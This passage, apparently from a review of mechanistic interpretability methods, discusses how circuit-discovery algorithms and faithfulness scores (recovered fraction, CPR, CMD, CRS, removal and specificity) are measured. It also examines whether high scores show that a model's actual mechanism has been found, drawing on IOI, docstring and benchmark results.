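Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the correct circuit. They tested three discovery algorithms that ablate with activations from other inputs, or approximate doing so, and none fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to score edges directly and treated the circuit without the disputed edge as correct. All three algorithms then recovered it perfectly.

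The same ambiguity exists in the IOI task. Zero ablation removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the components that compute this. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Mueller and colleagues say that the corrupt prompt and the score also define the task.

This also affects how to judge an algorithm by its overlap with a circuit that researchers found by hand. A low overlap may mean that the algorithm failed or that it solved a slightly different problem. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit at the level at which it is described, using edge ablation if it is a set of edges and testing at specific positions if it specifies them. For the other choices, they ask researchers to state exactly what they did and which task they expect the circuit to perform.

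### Overshoot

A circuit that leaves out harmful heads can recover more than 100% of the model's logit difference, whether ablation removes a head's effect or reverses it. Suppose a model's helpful heads add 7 to the logit difference and its harmful heads subtract 3, for a total of 4. If ablation removes a head's effect, a circuit with only the helpful heads has a logit difference of 7 and recovers 7/4, or 175%.

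If the ablation instead uses activations from a prompt with the names swapped, each ablated head shifts the logit difference in the opposite direction. The harmful heads then add 3 instead of subtracting it, so the circuit's logit difference is 7 + 3 = 10. With everything ablated, the logit difference is −4. The recovered fraction is (10 + 4)/(4 + 4), again 175%.

An overshoot of this kind means that the circuit leaves out something the model does, not that it explains the model better. KL divergence gives some protection because it penalises overshoot.

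Overshoot also affects how the score changes with circuit size. If a method adds helpful components first and harmful ones last, the recovered fraction climbs above 1 and then falls back to exactly 1, because the largest possible circuit is the full model.

### CPR and CMD

If one method finds a circuit with 2% of the edges that recovers 80%, and another finds one with 5% that recovers 90%, the recovered percentage alone isn't enough to tell which method is better. The MIB benchmark avoids this problem by comparing methods over a range of circuit sizes. Each method scores all the components, and the benchmark uses the resulting ranking to build circuits at ten sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model. It then measures each circuit's recovered fraction f, which is 0 for the fully ablated model.

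Mueller and colleagues summarise the resulting curve in two ways. If k is the circuit's share of the model, then

CPR = area under f(k), from k = 0 to 1

CMD = area under |1 − f(k)|, from k = 0 to 1

A higher integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better, and the best integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0. The benchmark estimates both areas with the trapezoidal rule, which multiplies the average of each pair of neighbouring values by the difference between their circuit sizes, then adds the results.

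Here are three invented rankings, with five sizes instead of ten:

| Ranking | 1% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful components first | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.62 | 0.67 |
| Largest effects first, helpful or harmful | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Random order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.74 |

For the first ranking, f averages 1.5 between sizes 50% and 100%, which adds 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 to its CPR. This ranking has by far the highest CPR, but its CMD is only slightly better than a random order's. The second ranking has an almost perfect CMD.

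Mueller and colleagues introduced two measures, CPR and CMD, because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some want to find the components that help the model do a task, and CPR measures this. Others want to explain everything the model does on the task, including the parts that make its performance worse, and CMD suits them better. CMD is also better when the behaviour is undesirable, since the aim is then to explain the behaviour, not to strengthen it.

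Any CPR above 1 includes overshoot, because a curve that never rises above 1 can't have an area of more than 1. CPR and CMD both depend mostly on very large circuits, because the stretch from 20% to 100% of the model accounts for 80% of the area. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at any size up to 1%, and everything from 2% upwards, would still have an excellent CMD of 0.014. The circuits that a person could realistically study have almost no influence on the score, since even 1% of the edges in GPT-2 small is over 300.

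### How current methods compare

In the benchmark's original results, the version of EAP-IG that blends the clean and corrupt inputs did best on average by both measures. Exact patching of every edge matched or beat it on IOI in GPT-2 small, but did much worse in a small Qwen model. Mueller and colleagues say this may be because they had to use fewer examples for exact patching, which is slow, or because measuring edges one at a time may not predict what happens when many are ablated together.

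Circuits chosen with activations from corrupt prompts also did better than those chosen with average activations. On IOI in GPT-2 small, ordinary EAP had a CMD of 0.03 with corrupt activations and 0.29 with averages. The benchmark also ablates with corrupt activations, so the gap probably comes more from the search matching the test, as in the compiled model, than from any general advantage of corrupt activations.

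*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the same benchmark with a private test set. The table shows some results for the IOI task.

| Method | GPT-2 CMD | GPT-2 CPR | Qwen-2.5 CMD | Qwen-2.5 CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (blended inputs) | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 |
| Average of four methods' scores | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.02 | 1.88 |
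| Filtering out edges with unstable signs | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.01 | 1.71 |
| Scoring whole paths from input to output | 0.02 | 2.24 | 0.57 | 0.35 |

Averaging several methods gave the strongest CPR scores. Filtering out edges whose effect varied in sign gave especially strong CMD scores. The path method did well in one model and badly in the other.

The CPR and CMD scores in a row of the table can't describe the same circuits. CMD is always at least as large as the distance between CPR and 1, apart from a small rounding error at the bottom of the size range, so a series of circuits with a CPR of 2.43 must have a CMD of at least about 1.43. Each method must have built separate circuits for the two measures, presumably by ranking edges by signed effect for CPR and by absolute effect for CMD.

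A method's rank on CMD is also a poor guide to its rank on CPR. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests RelP, a method that changes how gradients pass through the nonlinear parts of the model. On Llama 3.1, RelP had the best CMD on three of five tasks and the second best on the other two. In a later comparison, which used CPR and whole components instead of edges, RelP averaged only 0.72, while a version of integrated gradients averaged 1.30.

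That later comparison comes from *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), which also presents the method that now leads the benchmark. Matryoshka Attribution gives every component a score and trains the scores by gradient descent. At each step, it picks a random circuit size, keeps that many top-scoring components mostly intact, and mostly replaces the rest with their values from the corrupt prompt. It then adjusts the scores to raise the logit difference. Because the size changes at every step, training produces a single ranking that works for circuits of any size, each nested inside the next like Russian dolls.

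On the benchmark's private test set, the edge version of Matryoshka Attribution has an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. At least 4.6 of that 5.6 must be overshoot. On the validation set, its CPR for the IOI task in GPT-2 small is 10.59. If the full model had a logit difference of 4 and the ablated model −4, that CPR would mean an average logit difference of about 81. A circuit with such a large logit difference contains connections that raise the score, but it can't be a close description of how GPT-2 small usually does the task.

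Arora and colleagues themselves note two problems with CPR. Overshoot at some sizes can make up for poor performance at others, and large circuits dominate the area, so a random order gets about 0.25 just because the full model is included. They add a measure called compactness. For each circuit size, they calculate the share of prompts on which the right answer has a higher logit than the corrupt prompt's answer, then average over sizes on a logarithmic scale. Once the right answer has the higher logit, a larger gap doesn't raise the score.

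CPR and compactness can favor different methods when scoring the same edge rankings. On IOI in GPT-2 small, Matryoshka Attribution has a higher CPR than EAP-IG (10.59 versus 2.02) but a lower compactness score (0.74 versus 0.90). Over all twelve model-task combinations in the validation set, average compactness is 0.83 for Matryoshka Attribution and about 0.93 for EAP-IG. Training Matryoshka Attribution more often on small circuit sizes raises its average compactness to about 0.92 and only lowers its CPR from 6.59 to 6.29. It can therefore find good small circuits, but its higher CPR is not evidence that it finds better ones than EAP-IG.

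### A summary that favours small circuits

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, propose a summary that addresses the same two problems. Their circuit recognition score (CRS) caps each recovered fraction at 1 and averages over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale:

CRS = sum of w × min(1, f) / sum of w

Each circuit size gets a weight w equal to its spacing from neighbouring sizes on the logarithmic scale. With the benchmark's ten sizes, circuits with less than 10% of the components get about 60% of the weight, compared with about 7% in CPR.

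Two curves for subject–verb agreement in a Qwen model illustrate the difference. In one, even the smallest circuits recover much of the behaviour, while in the other, recovery stays at zero until the circuit contains about 1% of the components, then overshoots.

| Curve | CPR | 1 − CMD | CRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early recovery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Late recovery with overshoot | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

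The late curve scores slightly better on CPR and CMD, while the early curve scores clearly better on CRS. CMD penalises the overshoot, but here that penalty must be smaller than the benefit of being closer to 1 at other sizes.

CRS gives a circuit with a recovered fraction of 10 the same credit as one that matches the model exactly, so CMD is still needed to detect overshoot. For the three invented rankings above, CRS would be 0.81, 0.79 and 0.11. It separates both good rankings from the random one, but scores the one that overshoots slightly higher than the other good one.

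Vaidyanathan and colleagues use these measures to compare Matryoshka Attribution with their own method, JuntaLearner. JuntaLearner also trains a ranking by gradient descent, but it patches corrupt values into sets of components and looks for the sets where this does the most damage. It starts with large sets and shrinks them. In GPT-2 small, for example, the sets go from 20 heads to 10, 6, 3 and then 1.

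On the benchmark's twelve combinations of model and task, using circuits of whole components, Matryoshka Attribution has a higher CPR than JuntaLearner. Vaidyanathan and colleagues split the area under each curve into the parts below and above 1, and found that most of this lead came from the part above. Summed over the twelve cases, 1 − CMD is 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for Matryoshka Attribution, which gives average CMDs of 0.24 and 0.92. A random order would score about 0.75, so Matryoshka Attribution does worse than chance on CMD.

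That result reflects the training goal as much as the quality of the ranking. Arora and colleagues trained Matryoshka Attribution to maximise logit difference, which encourages overshoot. The method can also be trained for other goals, and a version trained to match the full model's output might do much better on CMD. Matryoshka Attribution also has the higher CRS for faithfulness on the benchmark, because its average curve rises earlier. This lead can't come from overshoot, since CRS caps the fractions at 1.

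### Removal and specificity

Faithfulness tests what a circuit can do when everything else is ablated. It doesn't test whether the intact model depends on the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure this with a score they call "kill", which patches the circuit and leaves the rest of the model to respond normally:

removal score = (full model − model with circuit patched) / (full model − model with everything patched)

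This score is the lost fraction from a noising experiment, applied to a whole circuit. A score of 1 means patching the circuit does as much damage as patching every candidate component.

As with denoising and noising a single component, faithfulness and the removal score agree if the components' contributions add up, but not if the components interact. A circuit that contains only one input to an OR gate has a faithfulness of 1 and a removal score of 0, while a circuit that contains only one input to an AND gate has a faithfulness of 0 and a removal score of 1. A large gap between the two scores is therefore a sign that the circuit is missing a component, either a backup for one it contains or one that has to work together with it.

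A high removal score can also be misleading, because some components are necessary for almost every task. In GPT-2 small, patching the first MLP layer alone destroys performance on every task that Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested. That layer has a removal score close to 1 for the IOI task, even though it isn't the IOI circuit.

Their specificity score, "net", subtracts the damage that patching the same circuit does to other tasks:

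specificity = min(1, removal score on this task) − average over other tasks of max(0, removal score on that task)

Suppose patching a circuit gives a removal score of 0.9 on IOI and scores of 0.4, 0.2, 0 and −0.1 on four other tasks. The negative score counts as 0, so that an improvement on one task can't hide damage to another. The average damage to the other tasks is therefore 0.15, and subtracting it from 0.9 gives a specificity of 0.75. Specificity is negative when patching the circuit damages the other tasks more, on average, than its own.

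In a Qwen model, ranking heads by signed EAP-IG scores gave removal scores as high as those of the best methods on four of five tasks, but specificity was negative on three of the five. The top heads for different tasks overlapped much more under this method than under exact patching, so it was probably finding general-purpose heads.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the methods on five tasks in each of three models, using attention heads as the components. The table gives each measure's average CRS over the fifteen combinations of task and model, and also the lowest score for two of the measures. "Single-head noising" means patching each head separately and ranking the heads by how much the logit difference falls.

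| Measure | JuntaLearner, default settings | Matryoshka Attribution | Single-head noising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, average | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Faithfulness, lowest | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Removal, average | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Specificity, average | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Specificity, lowest | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.12 |

Matryoshka Attribution has the best worst-case faithfulness, ahead of a version of JuntaLearner tuned separately for each combination (0.38). It also beats the default JuntaLearner on faithfulness in eight of the fifteen combinations, and leads on faithfulness measured by CPR. The default JuntaLearner does better on removal in twelve combinations and on specificity in thirteen.

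Each method does best on the test that resembles its training. Matryoshka Attribution trains by patching everything outside the circuit, as a faithfulness test does, while JuntaLearner trains by patching the circuit itself, as a removal test does. JuntaLearner also had an advantage in this comparison, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose its default settings for each model from a search of 572 training runs on these same tasks. They trained Matryoshka Attribution with the settings its authors had published for the benchmark.

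The last column is perhaps the most useful for choosing a method. Patching one head at a time requires no training and gives nearly the same averages as JuntaLearner's default. It is also two to eight times faster in GPT-2 small and the Qwen model. JuntaLearner is faster in the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, where it took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task and exact patching took 97.

When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ignored the sign of the same single-head effects and ranked heads by absolute size, average faithfulness fell from 0.59 to 0.50 and average specificity from 0.47 to 0.40. Including harmful heads doesn't raise CRS, so ranking them near the top wastes places in a small circuit. A researcher who also wants to explain the harmful heads might still prefer the absolute ranking.

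### Self-repair

Compensation like that of GPT-2 small's backup name movers is known as self-repair, or the Hydra effect. It affects removal scores but not faithfulness scores, at least when the circuit leaves out the backups. A removal test leaves the backups intact, so they can compensate for the ablated circuit, while a faithfulness test ablates them along with everything else outside the circuit.

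Self-repair can even reverse the apparent ranking of two groups of heads. Suppose the main name mover heads add 3 to the logit difference, while the backups add 0.5 when the main heads are working and 3.1 when they aren't. Silencing the main heads removes 3, but the backups add 2.6 more than before, so the logit difference falls by only 0.4. Silencing the backups lowers it by 0.5, so they appear slightly more important than the heads they back up.

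Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this pattern in the real circuit, where the backups scored 0.74 in a standard noising experiment and the main name movers only 0.14. They then repeated the experiment while holding some of the components downstream of the patch at their values from the clean run, so they couldn't react to it. Because researchers don't usually know in advance which heads are backups, the team averaged the results over many choices of which components to hold fixed. The main name movers now scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

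In the invented example, if the backups were held fixed at 0.5, silencing the main heads would lower the metric by the full 3. This drop better measures what those heads contribute in normal operation. The ordinary noising score is still the right one for predicting what will happen if someone removes them, because the real model compensates.

Holding downstream heads fixed has been less useful for finding circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues estimated that holding all eligible heads fixed during JuntaLearner's training lowered faithfulness, removal and specificity in GPT-2 small and Llama. In the Qwen model, it improved specificity but lowered the other two scores. Their default settings hold nothing fixed in any of the three models. Starting with large sets of heads and shrinking them improved all three scores in every model compared with training on single heads. A large set can contain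 both a main head and its backup, so patching the set reveals their joint effect without holding the backup fixed.

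## Whether a high recovered fraction means the mechanism has been found

Researchers who report that a circuit recovers 87% or 95% of a score usually also describe it as the way the model does the task. For that to follow, the circuit has to do better than an arbitrary set of components of the same size. It also has to match the model on individual prompts, including those the model gets wrong, and on other wordings of the task. If a search can return several such circuits, they should describe the same computation. Several studies, most from 2026, have tested these conditions, and a circuit can fail most of them while its recovered fraction stays high.

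### Comparison with random circuits

Random circuits are the easiest comparison to pass, because randomly chosen edges probably seldom form a complete path from the input to the output. Punzo and colleagues found animacy circuits in four models and compared each with a circuit of the same size made of randomly chosen edges. At the size where the discovered circuit first recovered 85% of the score, it was 86 to 94 percentage points ahead, so the random circuits recovered roughly nothing. This rules out the possibility that any circuit of that size would recover as much.

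A harder comparison starts with a working circuit and changes part of it. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the edges in the hand-traced IOI circuit with random edges from outside it. The original circuit gave the same answer as GPT-2 small on 99.0% of test prompts. Agreement averaged 94.7% with 5% of the edges replaced, 87.0% with 10% and 66.2% with 20%. A high score therefore helps narrow down the circuit but doesn't establish exactly which edges belong in it.

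Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned such comparisons into statistical tests. In one test, the researcher draws many random circuits and checks whether the candidate is closer to the full model than a chosen share of them, such as 90%. The researcher also chooses how to draw the random circuits, and this choice can make the test easy or hard to pass. Shi and colleagues conclude that the circuits researchers have found in trained models are "far from being random subnetworks".

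They also designed three stricter tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half of the prompts.
- **Independence:** with the circuit removed, the score of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge that the researcher has added to it at random.

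| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits hard-coded into a model's weights | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation ("docstring") | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Failing the equivalence test isn't very damaging, because the test counts how often the circuit falls short and ignores by how much. A circuit whose logit difference was 0.01 too low on every prompt would fail, while one that recovered 150% on half the prompts and 50% on the rest would pass. The other two failures are more informative, because they mean that something outside the IOI circuit still carries information about the task and that some edges inside it have no detectable effect. Shi and colleagues could remove 20% of the edges from two of the circuits with little effect on how well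 those circuits approximated the model.

A high recovered fraction doesn't by itself show that the mechanism has been found. Changing the output score, the baseline or the ablation wouldn't fix this, because a faithfulness test doesn't penalise a circuit for including edges that do nothing or for leaving out a second route.

### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits, assuming that the one with the higher score is better. Geng and colleagues tested this assumption on fourteen tasks. For four of them (IOI, Greater-Than, docstring and acronym completion), researchers had traced the circuits by hand in trained models. The other ten come from InterpBench, a collection of small, partly synthetic models whose builders specified the circuit in advance.

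They scored each circuit by its KL divergence from the full model on 100 prompts. Separately, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 new prompts, even when the model was wrong. (On Greater-Than, any valid year was enough.) For this second measure, they always ablated everything outside the circuit with activations from other prompts. A pair of circuits is "misranked" if the one with the better KL score is worse at reproducing the model's answers. A circuit could reproduce those answers and still compute them differently from the model.

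They then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task and compared only circuits of the same size, from the same method, for the same task. The table gives the results for the four tasks in trained models, with the same kind of ablation for the score and the standard. (Edge-SP is a method that learns by training which edges to keep.)

| Method | Pairs misranked | Average shortfall of the higher-scoring circuit in those pairs |
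|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

The shortfalls are small despite these high rates. One percentage point is one prompt in 100, so many of the misranked pairs are nearly tied and might switch order on another set of test prompts. On the InterpBench tasks, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 16.2%, and the average shortfalls were below 0.4 points.

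The choice of ablation affected the rankings much more than the choice of output score. Over all four methods, the share of pairs misranked in trained models was 18.0% with KL divergence, 16.4% with logit difference and 17.6% with probability difference. When Geng and colleagues computed KL divergence with average activations instead of activations from other prompts, the rate rose to 27.6%, and with zeros it rose to 41.2%. Part of that increase must come from a mismatch, because the standard of quality still used activations from other prompts.

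The InterpBench models give the clearest evidence against zero ablation, because their correct circuits are known. On one task, zero ablation misranked 72% of the comparisons between the known circuit and a randomly altered version of it. In those cases, the higher-scoring circuit's agreement with the model's answers was on average 61 percentage points lower than the other circuit's. Using activations from other prompts instead of zeros misranked at most 9.3% of comparisons on any of the ten tasks, and the average shortfall in agreement never exceeded 0.34 percentage points.

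Geng and colleagues think that ablation distorts the score because it changes the inputs that a circuit's components receive from outside the circuit. The circuit then runs under conditions that never occur in the intact model, and the circuit that performs best under them may not be the one that best matches the model. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs of circuits and restored the intact model's values on some of the excluded connections. In 96 of the pairs, they found a set of connections that, when restored, put the two circuits in the right order, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections they could choose from was enough.

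This is good evidence that the ablation can determine which circuit scores higher. It is weaker evidence of how often that happens, since they chose pairs whose misranking persisted on new prompts and tried up to 50 sets of connections for each pair. Trying that many sets might also overturn some correct rankings. Restoring the connections isn't a better way to score circuits either, because, as Geng and colleagues note, the restored values may supply information that the circuit wouldn't compute on its own.

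### Reproducing the model's mistakes

If a circuit is how the model does a task, it should make the same mistakes as the model. Zhang and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Geng's, checked this by measuring the circuit's agreement with the model separately on prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong.

An average score can easily miss the difference. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on only 884 of their 100,000 IOI prompts. A circuit that always chose the right name would give the same answer as the model on 99.1% of the prompts without reproducing a single mistake. The hand-traced circuit comes close to doing this. The table shows results with mean ablation, and the recovered fractions use the fully ablated model as zero. (Edge Pruning trains an adjustable gate on every edge.)

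| Task and circuit | Recovered fraction | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, traced by hand | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| IOI, EAP-IG | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| IOI, Edge Pruning | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| Docstring, traced by hand | 1.02 | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | 0.65 | 65.6% | 69.4% |

Each IOI prompt has only two candidate names, so the hand-traced circuit gives the right answer on about 85% of the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong.

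The docstring results are more troubling for the recovered fraction, because the model is wrong on 35% of the docstring prompts. If we weight the two columns accordingly, the hand-traced circuit gives the same answer as the model on about 62% of all prompts and the EAP-IG circuit on about 67%. The hand-traced circuit has the higher recovered fraction, 1.02 compared with 0.65, even though it matches the model less often.

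Circuits may match a model's mistakes less often than its right answers because models tend to make mistakes on close calls, where any small disturbance can flip the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this by pairing each mistake with a right answer that the model had chosen by a similar margin. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the explanation held up for one Llama-3.1-8B circuit with 2% of the model's edges. That circuit matched 80.0% of all the model's right answers but only 46.7% of the equally close ones, compared with 54.9% of its mistakes. On IOI, pairing made little difference to the results for the hand-traced circuit, which matched 94.9% of the close right answers and 14.8% of the mistakes.

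Replacing logit difference with KL divergence doesn't solve the problem either. The EAP-IG and Edge Pruning circuits already came from searches that used KL divergence, which rewards a circuit for matching the model's wrong answers too. The mixture of prompts matters more. When Zhang and colleagues gave mistakes half the weight in an ACDC search on IOI, the share of mistakes reproduced rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on the right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. The choice of ablation also matters. With activations from corrupt prompts, the hand-traced IOI circuit reproduces 40.6% of the mistakes, but its recovered fraction drops to 0.64.

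The hand-traced circuit also leaves out components that influence the model's choice. Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads to add at particular token positions and chose 63 additions. On 26,000 new prompts, these raised the share of the model's mistakes that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell by 0.4 percentage points. Random additions with the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the mistakes. Biasing the output towards the repeated name, by enough to reduce agreement on right answers equally, reproduced 20.4%.

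Some of the added heads carry information about the object being given. In a sentence ending "gave a bone to", for example, this information changes how strongly the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with the information for "snack", the circuit returned to the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts where it had newly reproduced the model's mistake. The published circuit is a good account of how GPT-2 small finds the right name, but it omits part of how the model chooses between the names.

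### One circuit for two mechanisms

Even a circuit that matches the model well may not describe a single mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* shows this by deliberately mixing tasks. In one experiment, half of the prompts asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to add two numbers, and the other half asked it to recall which object is in which box, a task called entity binding. Each circuit in the table contains 5% of the model's edges.

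| Prompts used to find the circuit | Recovered fraction on addition | Recovered fraction on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two single-task circuits are nearly useless on each other's task, but the mixed circuit does well on both. It seems to be mostly a combination of the two, since only 2% of its edges appear in neither. The result was more extreme in GPT-2 small, where a circuit for completing repeated sequences scored −0.47 on IOI, but a circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks scored 0.63 on both. Mixing doesn't always produce a circuit that does well on both tasks. With EAP instead of EAP-IG in the Llama experiment, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding.

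The same thing could happen among prompts that share a task label, where it would be easier to miss than between addition and entity binding. The paper therefore built 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the number of items or the kind of names. It found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants, counting a transfer as failed if the circuit scored lower than the target variant's own circuit by more than resampling noise could explain. Of 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7.

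Some of the losses are large. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the eighth box in a list scores 0.93 on those questions, while the circuit for questions about the first box scores 0.27 on them. On IOI, when "Mary" and "John" were replaced with "Person X" and "Person Y", the circuit found on either version failed on the other in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found with ordinary names scored 0.56 on the letter prompts, where the letter circuit scored 0.83. Other failures are slight, such as a Qwen circuit that counts as failing with a recovered fraction of 0.92 because the target variant's own circuit scored 0.98.

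A few scores between variants of the same task are negative. The clearest ones come from EAP circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small, but several of those circuits score below zero even on the prompts used to find them, so the negative scores don't show that a change of wording reverses the behaviour. The paper warns against treating these scores as evidence about mechanisms.

The prompts are the main problem here. The recovered fraction is accurate for the prompts used to compute it, but it doesn't show whether they all require the same computation, or whether other wordings would. The baselines matter less, because both circuits in a comparison are scored on the same prompts with the same clean and ablated values. A small gap between those values can't by itself make one circuit score lower than the other, though it can magnify an existing difference.

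### Different circuits for one mechanism

Wu and colleagues also conclude that a model can use different circuits for different wordings, mainly by comparing the circuits' edges. For each of three tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, they found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts written in several templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges across groups. Since the number of possible templates is unlimited, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a circuit that covers a whole task.

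However, circuits with different edges may still do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in which a prompt shows six words and later repeats the first five, and the model has to supply the sixth. They changed only how common the words were in the model's training data. In each of five Pythia models, they ran ACDC three times for each of four frequency ranges and a control, which produced 75 circuits.

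The circuits for different ranges contained different edges, and the circuits for rare words were larger. But edges that appeared only in the circuits for one range also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges common to most ranges were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal activations from different ranges were also interchangeable. Even repeated searches within a single range found different edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the algorithm picks one of many subgraphs that work equally well, and they call the apparent differences "phantom specialization".

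To check that their method could detect specialisation, they also trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue. The method detected the difference in all six models where direct ablation had confirmed that the two rules used different components. It can still miss advantages of roughly 1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy, and it doesn't test whether circuits differ in what they do at particular token positions.

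Whether such results are visible depends on what the researcher ablates. Many studies ablate only whole components, which leaves in place connections that the search rejected. This raised the circuits' accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. It also makes it hard to tell whether the selected edges do anything that the rejected ones don't. The problems in this study are therefore the ablation and the use of structural overlap as a measure of function.

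Wu and colleagues' near-zero overlap is lower than ordinary search noise would suggest. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery*, circuits found on two halves of the same prompts shared 58% of their combined edges. The median overlap was 54% for pairs of variants that transferred in both directions and 45% for pairs that transferred in neither. GPT-2 small may well use different computations for the two groups of templates. Testing each group's circuits on the other group's prompts would give more direct evidence.

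The transfer results in the two papers are compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed how common the words were but kept the form of the prompt the same, while many of the failed transfers in the other paper followed a change in the prompt's phrasing or in the position of the answer. The form of a prompt probably affects the computation more than the choice of words does, but this is a guess because the two papers use different tasks and models.

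### Faithfulness as a necessary check

One reply is that faithfulness was only meant as a necessary condition, so a high score shows that a circuit hasn't been ruled out. Zhang and colleagues defend their own test this way, calling the reproduction of errors "necessary, but not sufficient".

Much of the evidence fits the view that a high recovered fraction means the mechanism has been found. Circuits of random edges recover almost nothing. The ten known circuits in InterpBench match between 97.3% and 100% of the full models' answers, and agreement generally falls as random edges replace the correct ones. When patching uses activations from other prompts, circuits much worse than the known ones rarely score higher.

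But passing a check is a necessary condition only if the true mechanism always passes, and whether it does depends on the ablation. On some InterpBench tasks, the known circuit scores lower under zero ablation than badly damaged versions of itself. In trained models, a low score is harder to interpret. In Geng and colleagues' test, the hand-traced docstring circuit gives the same answer as the model on 34% of prompts. This could mean that the circuit is badly incomplete, or that the replacement activations disrupt components that would otherwise work properly. The score alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so it is safe to reject a circuit for a low score only if the result holds under more than one reasonable ablation.

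Automated methods search through an enormous number of possible subgraphs for one that scores well, and researchers then use the same kind of score as evidence that the search succeeded. A high score is weaker evidence when the circuit was selected for scoring well. Testing on new prompts protects against a circuit that fits the original prompts by chance, but not against one that exploits the ablation, because the ablation stays the same. Tests that the search didn't optimise for are more convincing, such as whether the circuit reproduces the model's mistakes, or whether it still scores well with different wording or a different ablation.

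### The 85% threshold

Researchers often turn the recovered fraction into a yes-or-no test. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* gives 80% or more as the usual target. Punzo and colleagues take the smallest circuit that reaches 85%, following Hanna and colleagues' procedure. Zhang and colleagues use the same cutoff to choose their EAP-IG and Edge Pruning circuits for IOI.

A single threshold for every task seems hard to justify. A circuit with a recovered fraction of 85% can keep most of the model's preference for the right answer or less than a third of it, depending on the baseline. Even with that score, it may fail completely on some prompts.

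Zhang and colleagues' circuits meet the same cutoff but differ in size and behavior. The EAP-IG circuit has 6,498 edges, while the Edge Pruning circuits have between 256 and 268. With mean ablation, the EAP-IG circuit reproduces more than three times as many of GPT-2 small's mistakes as the Edge Pruning circuits do.

A fixed threshold is more useful for comparing circuit sizes across models. Punzo and colleagues report that Qwen 3 4B needs 1.74% of its edges to reach 85% on animacy, while the other three models need between 7% and 13%. This comparison only requires the same threshold for every model, but a different threshold might change how the models rank, so a curve over several circuit sizes is safer.

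A threshold for claiming that a mechanism has been found should come from cases where the mechanism is known. The InterpBench circuits suggest a threshold above 85%, since none of them missed more than 2.7% of the full model's answers. The comparison is rough, because that figure measures matching answers, not a recovered fraction, and small synthetic models may have tidier circuits than trained language models.
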